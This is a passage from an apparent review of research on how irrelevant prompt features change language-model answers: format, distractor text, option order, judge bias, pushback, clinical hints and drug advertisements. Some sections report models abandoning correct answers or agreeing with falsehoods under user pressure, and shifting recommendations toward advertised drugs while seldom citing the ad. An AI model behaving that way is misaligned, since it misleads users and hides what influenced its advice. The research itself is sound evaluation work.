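| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 0.005 (scored by a judge) | 0.28 |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, average of 52 tasks | 0.16 (scored by exact match) | 0.015 |

The results of the two studies are consistent, because in both the variation was large when the scorer required an answer in a form that the prompt had not reliably led the model to use. Seleznyov and colleagues counted a written answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from minor normalisation, so a right answer with a few extra words was marked wrong. But their prompts contained two solved examples in the same format as the question. These show the model where the answer goes and what it looks like, so the probabilities at that position are a good guide to its choice. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had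 no solved examples and asked for the answer in many different forms.

Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the extra variation to greedy decoding. But Hua and colleagues also used greedy decoding and found very little variation when a judge scored the answers, so exact matching is the more likely cause. Having a judge score the written answers from the 52 tasks would show how much real sensitivity remains.

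Rigid scoring is appropriate when the model's output goes to a program that accepts only "B". In that setting "The answer is (B)" is a failure, and a format that often produces it should score low. A judge or a flexible set of rules is better for measuring whether the format affects which answer the model chooses.

Larger models vary less with format. On ten of the tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the spread for the two larger models still reached eight to ten points.

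Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues asked three students to grade the responses to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, though Hua and colleagues take the result as evidence that templates hardly matter. A single rewording would change fewer answers, because 12 templates give each question many chances to flip, and on MATH the templates also changed the solved examples. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because the responses were generated with greedy decoding.

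Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge is the clearest case. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the templates, yet correctness changed on 7 of the 50 questions that the students graded. A stable average is therefore weak evidence of stable answers. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of how language models make economic decisions, found that variation in the prompt explained little of the variation in the results. This supports using the tests to compare models, but some individual decisions may still depend on the wording.

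### Flips that cancel in the average

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) set out to measure this cancelling. They put irrelevant text before each question and recorded the effect on each question separately. The text consisted of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "yxpvkxik", with anything resembling a common English word filtered out. They inserted each of their ten 10,000-token contexts as an extra message between the system message and the question.

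The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (which covers many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (which is very difficult). The models answered each question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts, at temperature 1. Another model graded the answers. Reasoning was turned off, or set to its lowest level for models where it could not be turned off.

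Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without a context, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the average change for the question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Averaging $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions gives the usual change in accuracy. Instability (INS) averages the absolute values instead, so that gains and losses add up:

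$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) looks only at the harm. It sorts the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, written $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots$, and averages the loss over the worst $K$ percent, which is $m$ questions:

$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate WTD on the worst 10% of questions. If the probability of a correct answer falls by 0.5 on one of ten questions, rises by 0.5 on another and stays the same on the other eight, the average change is 0, but INS is $(0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.1$. The worst 10% is the one question where the probability fell, so WTD is 0.5.

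Neither INS nor WTD counts every flip. $\Delta_i$ averages over the contexts first, so if one context makes a question easier and another makes it harder, the two effects can cancel. Both measures therefore describe the average effect of adding this kind of text to the prompt, and can miss effects specific to one text.

Noise is a bigger problem here than for ordinary accuracy. If the model answers a question correctly half the time and the context has no effect, the accuracy of two batches of 20 answers will still differ by about 0.13 on average. Signed differences cancel out over many questions, but absolute differences do not. WTD is even more vulnerable because it selects the questions where chance made the results look worst.

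Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor from the answers given without a context. They randomly resample these answers to create a fake "before" and a fake "after" for every question, then calculate INS and WTD on the fake data. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the averages from the real results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw WTD was 20.6 points and the noise floor was 10.6, so more than half of the apparent damage was noise. They caution that the corrected figure is not an unbiased estimate of the effect. As a check, they also chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The results were similar and mostly slightly higher (12.0 instead of 10.0 for GPT-5.5).

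These are the corrected results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not move because its gains and losses cancelled out, but it lost almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Mistral Large 3 did worse, with a WTD above 50 on both GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest overall, with a WTD of at most 12.2 on each of the four benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond from reading nonsense first, with an INS of 13.6, the highest in the study. A high INS therefore does not indicate whether a model mostly gains or loses points.

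A model can also have a low WTD because it answers few questions correctly to begin with. GPT-4.1, for example, had a WTD of only 5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, where its initial accuracy was just 3.8%.

Some answers flipped on very easy questions. GPT-5.4 calculated 22/2 + 9 correctly when given the question alone, but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 when pseudo-words came before it. The pseudo-words also turned a wrong answer into a right one. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, the model answered Z without the pseudo-words and correctly chose E with them.

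The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and the tenth of questions that lost most in one model overlapped with the corresponding tenth in another only slightly more than expected by chance. Noise can't explain this result, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into two halves, the changes in the halves correlated at 0.73 on average. Each model therefore has a stable set of fragile questions, and someone deploying a model can't identify its at-risk inputs by testing a different one.

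Ambiguity did not predict which questions were fragile either, and the model's own uncertainty did so only weakly. Answers tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without any context (rank correlation 0.21), but this uncertainty did not predict the direction of the change.

Instability also differs between stages of a model's training, and in a finished model it depends on the length of the irrelevant text. Ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Longer text also affected different questions. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short irrelevant text therefore poorly predicts which answers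 will change in a long document.

Pseudo-words are an artificial distraction, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and a history of other questions and answers. All three caused instability, and the question-and-answer history gave the highest INS, perhaps because it looks most like the task. Questions that were fragile under one kind of text tended to be fragile under the others, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

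Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both INS and WTD and closed most of the gap with GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high did not reduce WTD further for either model. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where wrong answers usually come from misremembered facts rather than mistakes in working out the answer. The errors that remained in GPT-5.4 at high effort also suggest that reasoning corrects some kinds of mistake better than others. Calculation mistakes had nearly vanished, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

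So the figures in the table probably overstate the problem for anyone who uses these models with reasoning on. They are more relevant to applications that switch reasoning off to save time or money.

### Getting easy questions right every time

The newest models make so few mistakes on easy questions that their average accuracy hardly distinguishes them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often a model gets a simple task right on every attempt and in every version. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one question that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture.

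They ran each prompt six times. Their main score for a family is the probability that four attempts at each of its four prompts, chosen at random from the six, are all correct. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to prompt $j$, the score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This is a demanding standard. If a model gets three of the prompts right all six times and the fourth right five times, it is right on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%. But the family scores only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts at the fourth prompt avoid the error.

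Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last, with 68.7% and 18.6%.

Part of this gap reflects something other than sensitivity to irrelevant features. The variants keep the logic of the task, but some change the correct answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model stays correct, not whether it gives the same answer. Some failures are also random variation between repeated runs. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and about half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

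Noise plays a small part in GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. If they fell at random, the model would give 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time, but it actually does so 92.4% of the time. Its errors cluster on a few prompts that it fails nearly every time. Repeating one of the other prompts would never expose these errors, but trying variants does. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every attempt.

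Different models often failed the same prompt, unlike in the pseudo-word experiment, where each model had its own fragile questions. In one family of spatial-reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few errors. This pattern suggests that some variants are harder for current models, for example because one object in the picture partly hides another, so the errors don't necessarily show that a trivial change of wording or layout defeats the models. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception.

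Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a small panel had failed it, so the absolute scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. However, most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so the selection did not target those models individually.

Reasoning again helped more with some tasks than with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on tasks that depend on seeing a picture correctly.

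## What the failures look like in practice

### The order and labels of answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question leaves the correct answer unchanged, unless one of them reads "both A and B" or "all of the above". Yet in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found gaps in accuracy of roughly 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because they chose the best and worst orders separately for each question, and no user would meet the worst order every time.

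In a more natural test, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers to the same position (*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*). On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored about 53% with the original order, 68% when the correct answer was always A and 41% when it was always D. To separate the effect of the letters from that of the order, they also removed the letters and had the models choose by the text of the option. Most models' preference for particular options shrank, so much of it was a preference for a letter rather than for a place in the list.

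LLaMA is long obsolete, and option order can change fewer exam results in a stronger model. If a model scores 97% with each of two orders of the answer options, at most 6% of the questions can change between right and wrong. That limit does not apply to choices without a correct answer, such as which of five similar hotels to recommend. People ask models to choose from a list much more often than they send them exam questions, and a shopping assistant could favour the first item for a long time before anyone noticed.

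### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. A question about Lucy's bank balance, for example, also mentioned that Maria's monthly rent was $10. They varied the sentence's topic, the name in it and the size of the number. A model from the GPT-3 family got every variant right for at most 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form. This score is all-or-nothing, like the family score in *Humanity's First Exam*, and the model still got many individual variants right.

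In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the extra information look more relevant. In their best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five, although size doesn't affect the count. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points across the models tested, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. School problems seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so training on thousands of them could teach a model to use every number.

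A sentence unrelated to the problem can also cause wrong answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran an automated search for distracting sentences on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, then tested those sentences on reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. R1 makes few mistakes on such problems, so even a doubled error rate affects only a small share of them. The search also selected for sentences that cause errors, so a user's stray remark would usually have a smaller effect.

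By 2026 the outcome depended largely on whether the model reasoned before answering. In the pseudo-word experiment, high reasoning effort removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's calculation mistakes. This is indirect evidence about plausible but irrelevant sentences, which are harder to dismiss than nonsense. Such sentences are also more common, since people describing a problem with a bill or a recipe routinely include details that turn out not to matter.

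### Prompts about something else

Distracting text can also appear to improve performance. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system messages that have no apparent connection with the task and still raise accuracy. The search needed only the model's answers, and it worked as follows:

1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 candidate prompts built around a tone, a persona, a ritual or a layout. Its instructions ruled out any mention of the subject and any general advice, such as to check the result.
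2. A filter rejected every candidate that contained a word from a list made for that benchmark. For mathematics, the list included "equation", "calculate" and "number".
3. The target model answered training questions with each remaining prompt. The generator then wrote 24 variations on the best five, and the cycle ran three times, each time mostly on new questions.
4. A separate set of questions decided between the leading candidates, and a third set, which played no part in the search, supplied the final score.

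The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and story puzzles. PromptWizard is a program that optimises a prompt for a particular task, using information about what the task is. Zero-shot chain of thought is just an instruction to the model to work step by step.

| Model | Unrelated prompt | PromptWizard | Zero-shot chain of thought |
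|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 68.0% | 59.8% |

The unrelated prompt's advantage was largest on Qwen3.5-27B. On OLMo-3-7B the prompt only matched PromptWizard, and on the smallest model plain chain of thought did slightly better.

The comparison with chain of thought favours the unrelated prompt, which was the best of up to 96 candidates scored on labelled questions, while nobody tuned the chain-of-thought prompt. The five-point lead over PromptWizard is more informative, because PromptWizard also tunes its prompts on the benchmark.

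The ordinary prompts' low scores are a bigger reason for doubt. With chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of MATH500, a set of competition questions, although Qwen models of similar size were solving about 80% of comparable problems in 2024. Something in the set-up probably lowered these scores, perhaps a limit on response length or a strict rule for extracting the answer. If so, the winning prompts may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish and state its answer in the expected form.

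Batorski and colleagues ran a further experiment that fits this explanation. They had the generator write prompts made almost entirely of meaningless strings, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B reached 55.2% accuracy with these prompts and 54.4% with the readable unrelated ones. An instruction about the form of the answer is relevant to the task even when the surrounding text is unrelated.

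The prompts also transferred badly. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K with the prompt found for that benchmark, but 14.2% with the one found for medical questions. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so that prompt may have led the model to answer with a letter instead of a number. The prompts transferred much better between the two mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.3% with a single prompt chosen on all seven benchmarks together.

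Other searches looked for prompts that push the model towards a particular output. The best ones made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on 99.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. The generator wrote these prompts around themes of coming first, so they were not really "unrelated". With meaningless strings, the rate was only 56.7%. When the target was a prime number, the direct order succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the searched prompts.

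Nobody with a real task needs to search for such a prompt, because describing the task is easier. The finding matters more for developers, who often fill a system message with text about personality and tone. That text may change the model's accuracy, and they can only tell by testing the whole message.

### Unsupported hints and pushback

The 23-point effect mentioned at the start came from a user suggesting an answer in the original question. A user can also object after the model has answered. The objection "I don't think that's right" contains almost no evidence about a well-established fact, so it should almost never reverse the answer.

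For a report on climate information that they presented in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested whether 15 models would keep their correct answers when challenged. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, then offered made-up evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Every model gave up some correct answers, and some came to agree with falsehoods, for example that something other than carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for climate change. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points.

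About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That share covers only the answers that changed, and most of the correct answers seem to have survived. If both findings describe the same set of answers, disagreement alone overturned about a quarter of that set.

The kind of pressure in the test is realistic, but challenging only correct answers is not. Real users also object to wrong answers, probably more often than to right ones. In the test, every change of answer counted as a loss, so a model that sensibly reconsiders when challenged would look as bad as one that merely agrees with the user.

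The results also don't show which models are most at risk, because the report names only two of the 15 and gives no separate scores for this test, as Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. He tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate. Only one chatbot gave way, which his title identifies as ChatGPT. It stopped correcting him once he claimed to be a scientist. His 27 conversations are too few to rank the three products, but they suggest that the average of the 15 models may not describe the ones most people use.

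A University of Arizona study published in September 2026 covers longer conversations but older models. *Study: Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument*, from University of Arizona News, lists seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three from OpenAI, the oldest of which is GPT-3.5. The researchers repeated false statements during a conversation and also argued with the models more and more forcefully. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, where they have less knowledge to check a user's claim against. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within a conversation.

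DeepSeek-R1 was rated the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so the result may reflect the scoring more than the model. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. It would help to know how often the same second chance makes them abandon a correct answer. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the same faults persisted throughout the three years of the study, but the newest model in it dates from January 2025.

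Some hints deserve more weight because they come with reasoning from a qualified person. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 clinical cases, 20 times in each of three conditions. The models received the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with misleading input in the same form. The system message told them to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but the expert input still shifted their recommendations toward accurate ones and the misleading input toward harmful ones. The setup closely resembles a doctor asking for a second opinion. The expert's reasoning is relevant to the diagnosis, so a model should ignore it only when the doctor has asked for an independent view.

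The answer to a scientific question also should not depend on the language in which it is asked. In a separate part of the UNESCO and University College London report, models answered 88.6% of climate questions correctly in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. Lead author Leona Verdadero warned, as quoted by Global Issues, that many speakers of these languages live in regions especially exposed to climate change. The gap probably reflects the models' weaker command of the language more than a response to an irrelevant cue, but the effect on the person asking is the same.

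### Models that grade other texts

Developers often have one model grade the output of another, since human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, is the standard early test of such graders. They generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5, asked a grader which was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. Claude v1 usually chose whichever answer came first.

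The order in which a grader sees two answers is irrelevant to their quality, and such graders do compare answers in pairs in practice. But two answers from the same model are often about equally good, and then the order can easily determine which one the grader prefers. Graders are more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

To test whether language models prefer longer answers, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded them by repeating the items in other words, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each mistakenly preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

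Ordinary differences in length are harder to judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) asked one model for brief answers and for detailed ones, and had a grader compare both with the model's usual answers. The brief answers won 22.9% of the comparisons and the detailed ones 64.3%. Some of the detailed answers may have been more useful. But after a statistical adjustment for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%, which suggests most of the original difference came from length alone.

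Style can even outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that graders, both human and GPT-4, rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The supposed author of a text can also change how models rate it. *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) asked four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model, to rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. The models' ratings were largely similar when the prompt named no source. When it attributed the same text to a Chinese author, all four models agreed with it less.

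Most of these graders are now out of use, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The risk of bias is greatest when a grader judges overall quality. A grader that only checks whether a response matches a known answer, like the judge Hua and colleagues used, is much less likely to be swayed by style. Anyone who runs a grader can measure the effect of order by swapping the responses in each pair and counting the verdicts that change.

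### Decisions about people

Basu and Chakraborty apply their list of irrelevant features in ICE-Guard, a set of tests consisting of 3,000 short case descriptions from ten fields, such as sentencing, lending, hiring and medical treatment. Each description has two versions. A third of the pairs differ in a person's name or other demographic details, a third in the prestige of a source or credential, and the rest in phrasing, for example "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died". Eleven models each judged about 300 pairs, choosing from fixed options for decisions such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview.

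Prestige flipped 5.8% of the decisions, phrasing 5.0%, and demographic details 2.2%. The overall flip rate varied by model, from 1.1% for GLM-5 and 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have focused too much on demographic bias and too little on bias from prestige and phrasing.

Most of these rates are hard to distinguish from noise. As a baseline, Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 control pairs, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. Across the eleven models, 140 of about 3,260 pairs flipped, or 4.3%, which is below that baseline. The baseline can't be right for every model, since GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 flipped far less often than 5% even when a supposedly important feature changed. The baseline also mixes random variation with sensitivity to wording.

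The flip rates in finance are clearly too high to be noise. The prestige of the source flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations (95% confidence interval 15.7% to 31.5%), and phrasing flipped 20.4%. In hiring, credentials flipped 10.9% of decisions. Across the other eight fields, the average for prestige was only about 3%. So the claim that prestige matters more than demographic details rests largely on finance, where the source of an analysis may also be legitimate evidence. The result for phrasing is more troubling, because two ways of giving the same survival rate contain the same information.

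The low flip rates for names and race do not show that the problem has gone. Opus 4.6 changed none of its 100 or so decisions in the demographic pairs, but a model with a true flip rate of 3% would also produce no flips in about one in twenty tests of this size. A company that screened 10,000 applicants with a model that had a 3% flip rate could treat 300 of them differently because of a name. The flip rate also doesn't show whether the changes consistently favour one group.

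A reader would rarely spot these errors from a single decision. Basu and Chakraborty used another model to compare the written reasons for the two decisions in each flip. In 80% of the flips, the reasons had changed along with the decision. They call these flips "reasoned", but the new reasons don't justify the change, because the facts of the case are the same.

In another test, the model only extracted facts from the case into a fixed form, and a short program made the decision by explicit rules. Flips fell from 5.5% to zero for Kimi-K2.5 and from 5.3% to 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. In education, where the models had hardly flipped before, phrasing now flipped 16.3% of decisions. Fixed rules can amplify a small difference in how the model fills in the form, and somebody has to write sensible rules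 for each domain.

The cases are invented, in English and much tidier than real files. As a check, Basu and Chakraborty built 300 more from the criminal records of real defendants. GPT-5.2 flipped more often on these than the eleven models did on average on the invented ones. Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that the main results are conservative, but comparing one model with an average of eleven is weak support.

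### Tone, typing errors and social details in medical prompts

Patients make typing mistakes, hedge and exaggerate. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patient messages in nine ways without changing the clinical facts. For example, they added typing errors or extra spaces, made the tone more hesitant or more dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a doctor or have further tests. The edits made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. Dramatic language and slang had the largest effect.

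Extra spaces are clearly irrelevant to what care a patient needs. Tone is less clearly so, because a hesitant message may reflect real uncertainty about a symptom, and a doctor might reasonably ask more questions. But neither hesitation nor spelling is a good reason to tell someone to stay at home, and patients who write badly because of illness or limited English may be the ones who most need to be seen. The set-up resembles a clinic that uses a model to sort incoming messages, but the models tested are now old, and each had to decide from a single message without asking the patient questions.

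*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested social details instead of style. It added personas that varied in education, marital status and similar traits to reports of drug side effects from a US Food and Drug Administration database. GPT-4o and a smaller model specialised in medicine then predicted side effects, and the personas changed their predictions. Marital status does not alter how a drug acts on the body, but it may be linked to whether people take the drug as prescribed or report a problem, and the database contains only reported problems. The traits may therefore help predict what will appear in the database, even though they are irrelevant to how the drug acts.

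Making models ignore everything except symptoms and test results would remove useful behaviour along with the errors, because the right choice sometimes depends on what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on 22 cases of this kind, drawn from nearly 99,000 medical notes. Statements about patients' preferences changed the recommendations of all four models. On the study's index of how far the advice moved, a patient's attitude to risk had the largest effect, at 0.31, and a wish for more control over the decision had the smallest, at 0.09.

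### Drug advertisements

In *Pharmaceutical Advertising and Drug Recommendations by Consumer-Facing Artificial Intelligence* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026), Omar and colleagues tested whether paid advertisements influence which drugs models recommend. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, came immediately before the case. The advertisement described the product but didn't ask the model to recommend it.

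*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The study covered 258,559 responses in total, so chance cannot explain a difference this large. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

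The average combines very different results from the three companies' models. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper, reports increases of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. These were the versions available in February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

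The advertisements mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments, where one would expect a small influence to succeed. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or unsuitable drugs. Each answer could therefore pass a medical review, and the effect shows up only when someone compares many answers with and without the advertisement. Such a shift could still mean higher costs for patients and insurers, or different side effects, but Omar and colleagues did not study prescriptions, costs or outcomes.

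The models' explanations gave little sign of the advertisement's influence. When the models answered in free text, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses, and the rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change.

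An advertisement can contain true statements about a drug, so its text can be informative. But the manufacturer chooses those statements to sell the product, and its payment for the space has no bearing on which drug suits the patient. If a model already has the clinical evidence, the advertisement should hardly change its recommendation.

How closely the test resembles real use depends on whether a chat service passes advertisement text to the model. Jeannot notes that OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 for advertisements in ChatGPT. This effect cannot occur if a service only displays an advertisement beside the conversation, but it can if the text enters the prompt, for instance in a web page that the model reads during a search. The test also used only one advertisement and one question per conversation, and it left out specialised medical tools.

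Users may be able to counter some commercial influence themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied sponsored recommendations in twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

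## Finding out why irrelevant text changes the answer

The best correction depends on the cause. If a model tends to repeat words it has just read, deleting the irrelevant text should help. If a few of the model's components cause a user's hint to affect the answer, one could adjust those components. If a change of layout shifts the scores in the same direction every time, one could subtract that shift. If training creates the weakness, a lasting fix probably requires different training.

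Comparing a model's answers with and without a piece of text shows that the text affects the answer, but not how. To find out how, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes back, which gives causal evidence about the part they changed. A correlation between the errors and some part of the model or stage of training is weaker evidence, because something else may be causing both.

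### Copying words from the prompt

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short text before a simple factual question and recorded the score each model gave to a word from that text. The text was a true statement on the same subject, a true statement on another subject, a false statement or a single random word. The word's score rose in all five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, even when the word was random. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. False statements had a larger effect than true ones.

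Related text can also help. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but adding a sentence before it about Russian being spoken in Russia made "Spanish" more likely.

To find where the copying happens, they examined the attention heads. A head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. It computes a query vector $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token $j$ up to that point. Its output is

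$$W_O \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector and $W_O$ is a matrix of weights. The attention weights $a_j$ determine which tokens the head draws on, and the values determine what it takes from them.

Niu and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads that, when switched off, most widened the gap between the scores of the correct word and the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, the procedure selected 36 heads. On questions it had not used, distracting text raised the distracting word's average score from 8.75 to 12.99 with all heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with those 36 off. This is causal evidence that those heads produce the copying effect. However, the procedure selected a different set for each of 15 kinds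 of fact, ranging from 30 to 110 heads, so no single set controls copying for all of them.

Copying did not change the answers to the questions about capitals. The correct word ranked first in every condition. With all heads on and distracting text present, it still led the distracting word by 7.69 points, which made it about 2,200 times as likely.

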